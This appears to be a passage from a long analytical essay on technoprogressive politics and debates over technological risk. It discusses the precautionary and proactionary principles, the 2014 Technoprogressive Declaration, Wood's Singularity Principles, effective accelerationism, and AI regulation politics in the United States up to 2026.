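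6. Prioritise. Risks to humans and other intelligent life come before risks to other species, health before the environment (within limits), immediate threats before distant ones, proven threats before hypothetical ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.
7. Apply measures proportionally. Restrict an activity only if the harm is both significantly probable and severe, and discount the harm if people could adapt to it.
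8. Respect trade-offs. People weigh values differently, so let them choose for themselves where feasible.
9. Treat natural and technological risks alike.
10. Revisit each decision after enough time for conditions to have changed.

Many regulators could accept most of this. The clauses on openness and comparing options resemble the Wingspread procedure, and the tenth would have helped with European GM policy.

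The clause on the burden of proof reverses the Wingspread rule by letting a technology go ahead when the evidence is inconclusive. Max More complained that the precautionary principle "tilts the playing field", but this clause tilts it in the other direction, which is hard to reconcile with the demand for objective methods.

The proportionality clause has a more serious problem. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people. The expected loss is a million lives, which would justify very strict controls. But if 0.1% is not a "significant" probability, the clause allows none. When More summarizes the principle, he calls for measures in proportion to both the probability and the size of the harm. That would handle the case correctly, so the clause seems to be a repairable error. More also gives no rule for combining his priorities when they conflict. An engineered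 plague ranks low because it is hypothetical and may be distant, but high because it is irreversible.

The July 2005 text of *The Proactionary Principle* also lists what people would have gone without if earlier generations had widely applied the precautionary principle, including clean water, electricity and X-rays. The X-ray is an odd choice. Clarence Dally, who tested X-ray tubes for Thomas Edison, lost both arms to radiation damage and died in 1904. Banning X-rays would have been a great loss to medicine, but lead shielding was cheap, and using it earlier would have been just the kind of precaution that the Rio version supports.

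Max More thought there were options besides state regulation and doing nothing. He pointed to pressure from ethical investment funds as one alternative to restriction, and wanted regulatory agencies, "if involved", to use the proactionary principle.

Holbrook and Briggle (2013) observed in *Knowing and acting* that how much people think they need to know before acting likely depends on what they stand to gain or lose. A company that extracts fossil fuels profits from starting early and does not bear all the harm from contaminated water, while the people who drink the water would rather wait. If so, arguments about the burden of proof are partly about whose losses count, and better science alone will not settle them.

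The sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipinska turned More's rule into a political programme in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They expected the divide between proactionary and precautionary people to replace the one between left and right. More wanted to protect the freedom to innovate, whereas Fuller and Lipinska wanted the state to encourage people to take risks with their own bodies and genes, and to insure them against failure. They treated a person's genome as capital to invest. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller granted that a similar attitude to risk lay behind the then-recent financial crisis, but thought that over a longer period this attitude had vindicated the proactionary principle.

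This gives the welfare state a much larger role than More did, which technoprogressives might like. But a long-run gain for humanity does little for the people whom the experiments injure, and the poorest people would have the most reason to accept the state's incentives. Carrico's objection to drug trials that recruit people who cannot pay the rent applies more strongly here, because the state would do the recruiting.

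### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made a simpler case for the same default in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. People should be free to try new technologies without asking first, and policy should not start from hypothetical worst cases. The main argument is about losses that nobody sees. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims have names and lawyers. When it blocks a useful one, nobody can identify the patients who would have lived, so regulators have a standing incentive to be too cautious. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) applies this reasoning to AI and recalls Wilbur Wright's advice that anyone who wanted perfect safety should sit on a fence and watch the birds. (Effective accelerationists later went considerably further.)

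The Wright brothers mainly risked their own lives, and permissionless innovation is easiest to defend in such cases. Once aeroplanes carried passengers, the risks fell on others too, and in 1926 Congress introduced federal licences for pilots and aircraft, partly because the industry's leaders wanted them. They thought few people would fly until somebody made flying safer. Hughes later made the same argument about human enhancement.

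In a white paper described in Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir complain that some policymakers in the United States and Britain equate precaution with luddism to advance a libertarian agenda. Such an agenda does not make the argument for innovation wrong, but the luddite label is misleading because it covers both the Rio version of the precautionary principle and a ban on everything unproven.

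Dickinson (2026) defends the idea on legal grounds in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that people greet new technologies with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the existing general law of fraud, contract and injury can usually deal with the harm. He also argues that legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop, that large companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that outdated rules survive because agencies find them so laborious to revise. Dickinson accepts that new legislation is sometimes sensible, but wants it to be rare, modest and general.

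His points about capture and rules that outlive their reasons are strong, and European GM policy supports the second. But liability works only after the injury, and only if the victim can show what caused it. SEHN gave that difficulty as a reason for shifting the burden of proof. With asbestos, which harms people slowly, American courts held the manufacturers liable only decades after the early warnings, and the largest of them, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims. As Hughes had argued, courts can do little about a catastrophe that costs more than the responsible firm owns.

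### Where the early technoprogressives stood

Mike Treder, who later wrote *What is a Technoprogressive?*, co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Hughes counted among technoprogressive organisations. In *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, Treder (2003) rejected a "strict form" of precaution that requires inaction whenever action might pose a risk. He supported an "active form" that requires people to look for less risky alternatives and take responsibility for any remaining risks. He attributed this form to the Rio Declaration, but it goes further than the declaration's Principle 15, which contains no duty to look for alternatives.

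Treder wrote about molecular manufacturing, the hypothetical construction of products molecule by molecule. One fear was "gray goo", tiny machines that feed on living things and copy themselves without limit. The strict form of the precautionary principle would prohibit any research that might lead to it. Treder thought this would leave some pressing problems unsolved, hand the technology to less responsible people and leave everyone else too ignorant to deal with them. He also considered such a self-copying machine "mostly useless". If he was right, people would give up almost nothing by banning that one design, so the ban would meet Gardiner's condition about gains, but a ban on the whole field would not.

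The active form of the precautionary principle still led Treder to conclude that the safest option was a single development programme for the entire world, with widespread but restricted use of the results. A monopoly on such a powerful technology would itself be dangerous, and the plan depends on trusting whoever runs it. Treder did promise that the centre would publicly retract the proposal if someone found a fundamental flaw. In the 2026 commitments on dw2, Wood also favours precaution in proportion to the danger.

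Carrico put more weight on who takes part in the decision. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Dale Carrico on deliberative development*, he wrote that "deliberative development" was as central to his politics as sustainable development, and denied that it meant smooth progress managed by experts. His position is close to Stirling's. In *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia*, he argued that libertarian futurists appeal to a "natural" market much as bioconservatives appeal to a "natural" body, both to avoid democratic argument about costs and risks.

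Hughes was stricter on medical safety than his reputation suggests. In 2002 he wrote that enhancements must be "proven safe before being used", which puts the burden of proof on their proponents, as the Wingspread participants did. He wanted a public regulator strong enough to resist both companies and frightened voters, partly because frauds and medical disasters would discredit the whole field. He disagreed with bioconservatives about which harms should count. In 2009 he called for vigorous, independent regulation of safety and effectiveness, and opposed bans based on vaguely defined damage to the family or social solidarity. The boundary between medical and social harms is not always clear, since inequality is a social harm too, though his remedy for inequality was public funding rather than a ban.

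These early texts contain little about faster approval, which Hughes now wants for longevity therapies. He then hoped to speed up medicine mainly through public research funding and narrower patents. He also wanted looser rules for some drugs, including cognitive enhancers such as modafinil, and thought the strictness of the law should depend on evidence of harm.

Hughes also warned that if one country restricts enhancement, the rich will travel to another for it and only the poor will go without. This is a good argument against a national ban, but it also applies to his own safety rules. If a country requires long trials for an anti-aging drug, its wealthier citizens will fly to clinics in countries that don't, unless those countries adopt similar standards.

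## The Technoprogressive Declaration and what followed, 2014 to 2022

In 2014 a few technoprogressives tried to give their movement a common programme. They wrote it at TransVision, an international transhumanist conference that Technoprog hosted in Paris from 20 to 22 November. Many French critics equated American transhumanism with free-market extremism. According to The Kurzweil Library's *TransVision 2014* (2014), Technoprog therefore made social justice the theme and wanted to hear from people who expected human enhancement to increase inequality.

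The most detailed account of the conference comes from opponents. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Trois jours chez les transhumanistes*, a French anti-technology pamphlet from February 2015, is narrated by a fictional cyborg and is hostile and often insulting. The group counted about 80 people in a half-empty lecture hall, including some twenty speakers and many journalists. It also reported that three American organisations had paid for the event: the IEET, Humanity+ and Terasem, the foundation of the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt.

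The drafters met on the evening of Friday 21 November. Hughes represented the IEET, Wood came from London Futurists, and Amon Twyman, a psychologist, spoke for two linked groups, Zero State and the Institute for Social Futurism. The rest were members of Technoprog. The next day, Hughes (2014) published the text as *Technoprogressive Declaration* and asked for signatures by the end of the year.

Hughes and Twyman had somewhat different hopes for it. According to the IEET's summary, Hughes's conference talk was about building progressive coalitions and countering "the hegemony of billionaires, neoreactionaries, and corporations" among transhumanists. Twyman (2014), in *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, wanted to get beyond left and right where possible.

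IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* (2015) lists seven organisations and 56 people who had signed the Declaration by 18 January 2015. They included the philosophers Susan Schneider and Russell Blackford, and Steve Fuller, whose *Proactionary Imperative* had come out that year. Rothblatt also signed, as did Natasha Vita-More, the chair of Humanity+, whom the pamphleteers described as a libertarian. This breadth suited Twyman's purpose better than Hughes's. Roux later called the Declaration widely signed, though the 56 people listed in 2015 were few compared with the roughly 2,000 members he attributed to the World Transhumanist Association a decade earlier.

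### What the drafters wanted

The drafters' central claim was that human emancipation requires both technological progress and democracy. They therefore wanted to show left-wing movements what technology could do for their causes, and to persuade other futurists that technologies had to be well regulated and available to everyone.

The drafters hoped for alliances with organisations of workers and the unemployed, and with movements for reproductive rights, drug law reform, disability rights, sexual and gender minorities, and digital rights. They saw individual self-determination as the common ground. This fits reproductive rights and drug law reform well, because both concern control over one's own body or mind, but it fits labour less well. Workers who lose their jobs to machines need money and bargaining power more than they need fewer restrictions, and the drafters dealt with that problem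 separately.

Disability was a difficult case for the drafters, who offered access to "assistive and curative technologies", because some disabled people reject the idea that they need a cure. Technoprog had invited deaf people who refuse cochlear implants to the conference. According to the pamphleteers, Roux told them that they and the transhumanists were both resisting the normalisation of the body. Both groups agree on the right to refuse an implant. But people who want research into cures for deafness and people who don't think deafness needs curing will still disagree about how to spend a health budget.

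All seven organisations that had signed by January 2015 were transhumanist or futurist groups. No trade union, disability organisation or digital rights group had signed.

The Technoprogressive Declaration called for governments to spend far more on anti-aging research and to give everyone access to the resulting therapies. It gave no figure, but IEET's *Transpolitica Manifesto*, from a related political project, proposed moving 20% of the public money for research on specific diseases to research on aging. It argued that aging contributes to cancer, heart disease, stroke and dementia, so one treatment might delay them all. That is a good reason to fund aging research, but a weaker reason to take a fifth of the budget from research on specific diseases, because in 2014 no trial had shown that any treatment slowed aging in humans.

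They also declared that there is "no distinction" between therapy and enhancement. Health services use this distinction, however roughly, to decide what to pay for. A service that abandons it and still promises universal access must either pay for every improvement anyone wants or find another rule, such as funding whatever adds the most healthy years per pound spent.

The Declaration forecasts that AI and robots will increasingly destroy more jobs than they create, and concludes that everyone should have a guaranteed income, health care and lifelong education. It also says that nobody should have to toil, which would be a reason for a guaranteed income even if the forecast were wrong. It does not say how large the income should be or who should pay for it. In 2014, paying $10,000 a year to each of roughly 245 million American adults would have cost about $2.45 trillion, when total federal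 spending was about $3.5 trillion. Higher taxes on the rich and savings on existing benefits could have covered part of that, but the country would still have needed a very different tax system.

The demand for rights for "all persons, human or not" came from Hughes's earlier work on personhood. The drafters did not define a person, so they avoided the problem of newborn babies. They promised rights to every *person* but an income to every *human being*. If a computer program were a person and somebody made a million copies of it, a government would have to decide whether each copy could vote.

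Finally, the drafters wanted to join movements working to reduce existential risks and to educate them about threats that the drafters thought these movements did "not yet take seriously". This approach would have suited campaigners against nuclear weapons better than specialists in existential risk, who already took AI very seriously. Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had published *Superintelligence* that summer, and his colleague Anders Sandberg spoke at the Paris conference.

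### Goals without a decision rule

The Technoprogressive Declaration calls for technologies to be "well-regulated" and also for faster approval of drugs and devices. Suppose a company tests an anti-aging pill on 2,000 people for two years and finds no serious harm. If the pill kills one user in 10,000, the trial would most likely have missed it, because the expected number of deaths among 2,000 people is 0.2. Among 100 million users, the pill would kill 10,000. But if the pill works, a longer trial would also lead to deaths by delaying its approval. The Declaration gives a regulator no way to choose between approving the pill and requiring a longer trial. The Wingspread statement and Max More's proactionary principle do, because each specifies who bears the burden of proof.

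The drafters also did not say who would restrain the regulators. An industry can capture the agency meant to control it, as the economist George Stigler had argued in 1971, and a government can use its control of technology against its own citizens. In the IEET essay that set out his 2025 policy agenda, Hughes wrote that the authoritarian threats to liberal democracy "were not yet clear" when the group met in Paris. That helps to explain why the drafters neglected government abuse, but not why they neglected regulatory capture, which was already a familiar problem.

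A page of text from one evening's meeting could hardly have settled all this. The drafters wanted allies, and a detailed rule about burdens of proof might have driven some away. Fuller and Hughes could both sign partly because neither had to say how much risk a regulator should accept.

### Critics

The Declaration attracted little published criticism. An online journal, the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, reposted it and published two commentaries, each two pages long. One was by Alexandra Argamakova of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and the other was *Comments on the Technoprogressive Declaration* (2014) by Elisa Vecchione of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. The journal's listing for the Declaration includes no reply from the drafters.

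Pièces et main d'œuvre made a more substantial objection to the politics of the conference. Transhumanists say that nobody has to adopt a new technology, but they also say that it will transform society, and anyone who refuses it then has no place in that society. The pamphleteers pointed out that everyone at the conference carried a smartphone or something similar. People were free to do without one, but it was hard to stay in touch with others who organised their lives through theirs.

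The entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre, one of the speakers, had made much the same point as a prediction. He said that 28% of Americans would accept selecting embryos for intelligence, and that the rest would soon accept it too unless they wanted their children to be servants to the others' children.

Universal access does not answer this objection, and may strengthen it. If only the rich can afford a memory drug, most students still compete with others who don't take it. If the state gives it to everyone, a student who refuses it competes against a whole class of people who take it. When the drug's only benefit is a higher rank, students as a group gain nothing and still bear the side effects.

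Technoprogressives could reply that literacy works the same way. People who cannot read are at a severe disadvantage because nearly everyone else can, yet few people think this is a reason to teach fewer children. But literacy also has large benefits that don't depend on outdoing anyone, and so would resistance to disease. The objection is therefore strongest against enhancements that mainly help people compete, and a right to refuse those would need protection in schools and workplaces.

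Alexander Thomas later argued in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* that transhumanism in general is deeply entwined with capitalist ideology. The Declaration's demands for redistribution are evidence against applying that charge to every transhumanist, though technoprogressives did accept Rothblatt's money.

### Brussels, 2017

Technoprogressives took up the declaration again at the next TransVision conference that Technoprog organised, in Brussels from 9 to 11 November 2017. The organisers announced that transhumanists from 20 countries had united around the declaration, and asked the World Health Organization to include longevity in its programme for 2019 to 2023.

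The participants kept the original wording and added ten clarifications, which Wood published on dw2. In several of these, they called for controls on power, including regular elections to hold representatives to account, peaceful transfers of power, a free press and independent courts. These are partial checks on regulators. A journalist can expose an agency that hides safety data, and a judge can overturn an unlawful decision. But a voter who dislikes one decision about gene therapy has only one vote to cast on that and everything else the government has done.

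The participants also wanted regulation to be "adaptive and agile". A regulator who can change a rule in a week can correct a mistake quickly, but opponents then have only a week to notice a bad change and object. The participants did not discuss this drawback. They thought democracy should put into practice "the best insights of the community" instead of the opinions of the loudest and richest, but they did not explain who would identify those insights.

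Some of the clarifications made the Declaration more moderate. The participants now rejected any "hard" distinction between therapy and enhancement, which leaves room for a rough one. They still wanted to free people from toil but added that hard work can be good for people and society. On non-human persons, they offered rights to animals and synthetic beings as technology made them more sentient and intelligent. An ordinary chimpanzee might qualify under the 2014 wording, and Hughes had argued that great apes should, but the 2017 clarification covers only enhanced apes.

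### RAFT 2035 and the Technoprogressive New Deal

Wood then tried to turn the general aims into targets with dates. In June 2019 he asked for comments on a set of goals for Britain in 2035 (Wood 2019, *Feedback on what goals the UK should have in mind for 2035*) on behalf of the Transhumanist Party UK, which Twyman had co-founded. Vice's *The first transhumanist to run for UK office* had reported that Twyman planned to stand for Parliament in Kingston, but he withdrew, and the party decided to look for a seat where voters might be more open to new ideas.

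One proposed goal was a continuous human presence on Mars. The Alternative UK's *The Transhumanist Party wants your input* called it the most outlandish of the proposals but praised the reasoning that living on another planet would make humanity more outward-looking. A deadline makes a goal easier to check but doesn't show that the goal is worth its cost. A Mars settlement would also do little about the inequality the Declaration criticized.

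The project became RAFT 2035, short for a roadmap towards abundance, flourishing and transcendence. Wood planned a short book for January 2020, based on scripts from his earlier "Technoprogressive roadmap" videos. Transpolitica's *RAFT 2035* announced that the words "transhumanist" and "technoprogressive" would move into the background, because the first provoked hostility and the second had negative connotations in some circles. Wood had helped draft the Declaration, and about five years later he thought its policies might do better without the technoprogressive label.

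He nevertheless used the name again for the Technoprogressive New Deal, which drew on the book and on the various Green New Deals. London Futurists presented it at a public meeting as a work in progress. Its eight parts covered a social contract for a world with less paid work, a replacement for gross domestic product (GDP) as the measure of economic success, investment in overcoming human limitations, regulation, the environment, international conflict, which parts of human nature to keep, and political alliances.

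The proposal to replace GDP follows from the technoprogressive view of progress. GDP measures the value of what an economy produces. If a cheap pill replaced years of expensive hospital treatment, GDP could fall even as people lived longer. Wood still framed most of the other parts as questions, including how to regulate large technology companies, how free people should be to try new drugs, and which alliances the movement should cultivate.

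### The Singularity Principles

Wood came closer to a set of rules in the Singularity Principles, which he first published in the last chapter of his 2021 book *Vital Foresight* and then expanded into a book of their own. By "the Singularity" he means the arrival of artificial general intelligence and the transformation of human life that would follow. The principles also cover nanotechnology, biotechnology and technologies that alter the mind. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* lists 21 of them in four groups:

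- Analysing goals and outcomes: question desirability, clarify externalities (costs that fall on other people), require peer reviews, involve multiple perspectives, analyse the whole system, and anticipate fat tails (extreme outcomes that are likelier than they seem).
- Desirable characteristics of a technology: reject opacity, promote resilience, verifiability and auditability, and clarify both the risks to users and the trade-offs.
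- Responsible development: insist on accountability, penalise disinformation, design for cooperation, analyse via simulations, and maintain human oversight.
- Evolution and enforcement: build consensus, provide incentives to address omissions, halt development if developers do not uphold the principles, and put the principles into law.

The Declaration set out what governments and movements should pursue. Many of these principles specify what a developer should do before releasing a product, so an outsider can check whether the developer did it.

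Wood explained the development rules in Transpolitica's *Responsible development*. Accountability would stop software companies from using one-sided licences to escape responsibility when their products cause damage. He wanted legal penalties for cutting corners, regular reviews to find loopholes, and protection for inspectors against vindictive lawsuits. A company that discovered a fault through an audit and then denied it would face a further penalty for disinformation.

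Simulations would let developers test a technology under stress before anyone depended on it. Wood accepted that simulations cannot anticipate everything, but thought public funding would improve them. A product can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers who measured the cars' emissions on the road found that they reached up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Developers therefore also need to monitor a technology after its release.

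Human oversight means that people review and approve what AI systems propose. Wood suggested that several independent AI systems check each proposal, that people make the final decision in any serious or contentious matter, and that they practise deciding without AI so that they don't lose the skill. If an AI system proposes 10,000 changes a day and each takes five minutes to review, review would occupy about 100 people full-time. Reviewing only the serious proposals takes less time, but somebody has to pick them out, and if an AI system does that, people will never see the dangerous proposals that it wrongly classifies as not serious.

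Wood argued that humans should stay in control because AI systems are "for the time being" limited in their general understanding. This reason weakens as the systems improve. A more durable reason would be that citizens can vote out or prosecute a human decision-maker.

The rule about halting development adds a default for when things go wrong, which the Declaration lacked. If developers cannot follow a principle adequately, and something blocks attempts to fix this, they must stop development until they can. In Transpolitica's *Evolution and enforcement*, Wood compared the rule to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line could pull to stop the line. Stopping slowed production at first but made the cars more reliable.

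Toyota gained from the better cars, so it had its own reason to let workers stop the line. A company that halts a risky AI project bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Much also depends on how "adequately" is interpreted. In 2022 nobody could fully explain how a large neural network produced its answers, so "reject opacity" could have halted most advanced AI research or almost none of it, depending on how strictly it was read. Wood did not name a body to decide which reading applied.

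Wood recognised that companies would resist, and that they could use secrecy and compliant politicians to do it. He proposed laws with strong public support, and cited as a precedent the American antitrust legislation that reduced the power of the railway, steel, tobacco and oil companies from the 1890s. He also warned that politicians can become too powerful, and wanted society to watch them as closely as it watches companies. The antitrust precedent shows that governments can sometimes control very large firms, but that this can take a long time. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, and the Supreme Court did not order the break-up of Standard Oil until 1911. Wood wanted laws to be revised faster, and wanted international rules so that companies that stopped would not lose to competitors elsewhere.

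## Accelerationism and the technoprogressive answer, 2022 to 2026

While Wood was drafting rules for halting dangerous projects, other technologists began to argue that slowing down was the real danger. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many effective altruists fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) explained their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

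They started from a proposal by another physicist, Jeremy England, that matter exposed to a source of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord saw life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective forms of this process. They concluded that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation capture more energy. Even if the physics is right, it gives nobody a reason to help. A reader commented on the post that a doctor could use the same argument to justify leaving a cancer untreated, since the patient's body would return useful nutrients to the ecosystem.

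The two founders also had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they could count a universe of intelligent machines without humans as a success. They dismissed the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, because they expected the unconscious ones to lose the evolutionary competition. They gave no evidence that consciousness helps a machine compete.

Most people who want faster AI don't need these ideas to argue for it. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, listed Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but he made a more conventional case, based mainly on economics.

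### Growth, jobs and the cost of delay

Andreessen believes everything good depends on growth. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and since birth rates are falling and resources are limited, only technology can keep it going. Small differences in growth add up. An economy that grows by 1% a year is 2.7 times as large after a century, while one that grows by 3% is 19 times as large. If regulation permanently slowed growth, people a century from now would be much poorer than they would otherwise be, and governments would have less money for the health care and basic income that technoprogressives want.

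A delay lowers incomes much less than a permanent slowdown in growth does. If the whole economy stood still for a year and then went back to growing by 3% a year, incomes in every later year would be about 3% lower than they would have been. Postponing a single technology by a year would usually reduce them far less. The argument from growth is therefore strong against rules that permanently slow all innovation, but weak against a few months of safety tests on one AI model.

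Andreessen argues that ordinary people benefit from technology, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technologies create. The other 98% goes to everyone else, mostly through lower prices. The estimate is good evidence that American consumers as a group gained far more than innovators in the second half of the twentieth century. It does not show how consumers shared the gain, and it leaves out harm to third parties, such as pollution. Companies might keep more of the value of AI if only a few of them can build the best systems.

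Andreessen rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He expects plenty of jobs however good machines become, because of comparative advantage. Even if a machine is better than a person at everything, it makes sense for the person to do the tasks where the machine's lead is smallest and for the machine to do the rest.

The theory shows that people would have something useful to do, but not that it would pay enough to live on. If an AI system can do an hour of someone's work for $1, and there are enough chips to run as many copies as employers want, nobody will pay a person much more than $1 for that hour. Wages would hold up better if customers insisted on dealing with a human, or if chips stayed scarce, because employers would then save them for more valuable work. Andreessen points to 300 years in which technology raised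 wages, but the machines of those centuries could do only part of what workers did.

His most emotive argument is that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". If AI led to medicines that saved a million lives a year, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths, and those would matter as much as deaths in an AI accident. But the world has about 8 billion people, so if a year of extra safety work cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than one in 8,000, it would save more lives in expectation than the delay would lose, even without counting future generations.

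Andreessen avoids this comparison by calling "existential risk" one of the names for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. He would do better to argue that a year's delay would not reduce the risk by even one in 8,000, perhaps because less careful developers would catch up.

### Dispersed knowledge and captured regulators

Andreessen's case against central control relies on Hayek, who argued that no planner can know what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own circumstances. Prices combine that knowledge without anybody collecting it. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators rely on models that are too simple for a chaotic economy, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy can damage every level below it. They prefer many competing experiments, citing a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that a population's average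 fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness within it.

These are good reasons not to let a government choose which AI products to build, but weaker reasons to oppose safety rules. Prices reflect what buyers and sellers care about, and neither has to care about harm to strangers. Hayek himself accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours. Rules that make developers publish their test results also spread knowledge that would otherwise stay inside the company. Fisher's theorem describes populations in which the unfit die out and the rest survive, so it is no reassurance about an experiment that could kill everybody.

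Andreessen also warned that regulation would protect large companies from their competitors. He said on a podcast, quoted in Fortune (2023), that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", where nobody could enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers". He compared the situation to Prohibition, when sincere reformers wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers wanted the profits from selling it illegally.

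This is a fair criticism of technoprogressives, whose 2014 declaration did not address the problem. Legislators can exempt small developers, though companies will then lobby over who counts as small. Companies that want no rules can also capture politicians. By 2026 wealthy donors, with Andreessen among the largest, were spending heavily to keep AI regulation light.

### Accelerationists and Washington

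*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described President Trump's approach to AI as "accelerationist". His administration's main legal target was state regulation. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that the order worried officials in California, the state with the most such laws. The following June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The dispute was still going on in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the group had contested every federal attempt to override the states since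 the executive order.

Accelerationists who want a single national rulebook have trouble reconciling it with their own principles. If variation and competition produce better results than control from the top, fifty states trying different rules should be a good thing. Jezos and bayeslord even liked the idea of an "archipelago" of small online states competing for members. An accelerationist could reasonably reply that a company that sells everywhere has to satisfy the strictest large state, so California would in effect make the rules for the whole country. But that argument is about the cost of complying with many rules and has little to do with dispersed knowledge.

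Officials also attacked effective altruists by name. Roytburg (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) found that the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy. In one post, an account linked to the Department of War declared that the United States would never be "an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*).

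Yet the same administration intervened abruptly in the AI industry. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives thought this improvised approach did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The industry had donated heavily to Trump in the hope of being left alone, and it was now asking for formal rules. 404 Media made the same point in its headline, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

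The episode supports the technoprogressive premise that institutions matter. A government can stop a company from selling its product even without an AI statute, but without one the company has less idea of when that might happen or what it must do to prevent it.

Foster (2026) reported in *AI leaders call for a slowdown* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in September calling the pace of AI development unsafe. Parekh wrote that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day to slow down, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed the idea and the American and Chinese governments did not take it up. Fortune reported that Trump resisted the calls. By late 2026, then, the White House was more accelerationist than the heads of several leading AI companies.

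The campaign money went to two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

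Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, one of the two politicians whose proposals the IEET had called technoprogressive that May. Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the AI and cryptocurrency industries, counted together, had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to finish.

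These results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI policy, because most of the Republicans supported by either AI network lost. But they suggest that the money bought less than the donors had hoped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) argues that this could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

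It is unclear how much e/acc influenced this political activity. Andreessen is a direct link, since he praised Jezos and then funded campaigns. But American businesses opposed regulation long before 2022, and most did so without the thermodynamic arguments that e/acc uses.

### Choosing what to speed up

Several writers have rejected the choice between speeding up technology and slowing it down. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that nobody can permanently prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence which technologies arrive first. He proposed "differential technological development", delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Governments could, for example, fund vaccines and diagnostic tests while trying to slow the spread of biological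 weapons.

Suppose terrorists will be able to make a new pathogen in ten years, a vaccine will take twelve, and each unprotected year carries a 3% chance of catastrophe. The risk over the two-year gap is about 6%. Finishing the vaccine two years sooner would close the gap, and so would delaying the pathogen by two years. Accelerationists could point out that if all research went twice as fast, the pathogen would arrive after five years and the vaccine after six, leaving a gap of only one year. But faster research may not shorten the time needed for trials and factories. If it brought the vaccine forward by only one year, to year eleven, the gap would grow to six years and the risk to about 17%.

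Bostrom's idea is compatible with almost any politics. A government, a philanthropist or a military laboratory could apply it, and he did not say who should decide which technologies are dangerous. A technoprogressive would want an elected government to decide, and would also ask who can afford the vaccine. Classifying technologies is also difficult in practice, because a program that finds security flaws is equally useful to the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

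Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned differential development into a movement a month after Andreessen's manifesto. In his essay *My Techno-Optimism*, he agreed that most technology is very beneficial and that delaying it does great harm, but he thought AI was an exception because it could end human control. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted more work on things like clean indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true online. A good air filter, for example, protects everyone in the room without anyone having to decide beforehand who is dangerous.

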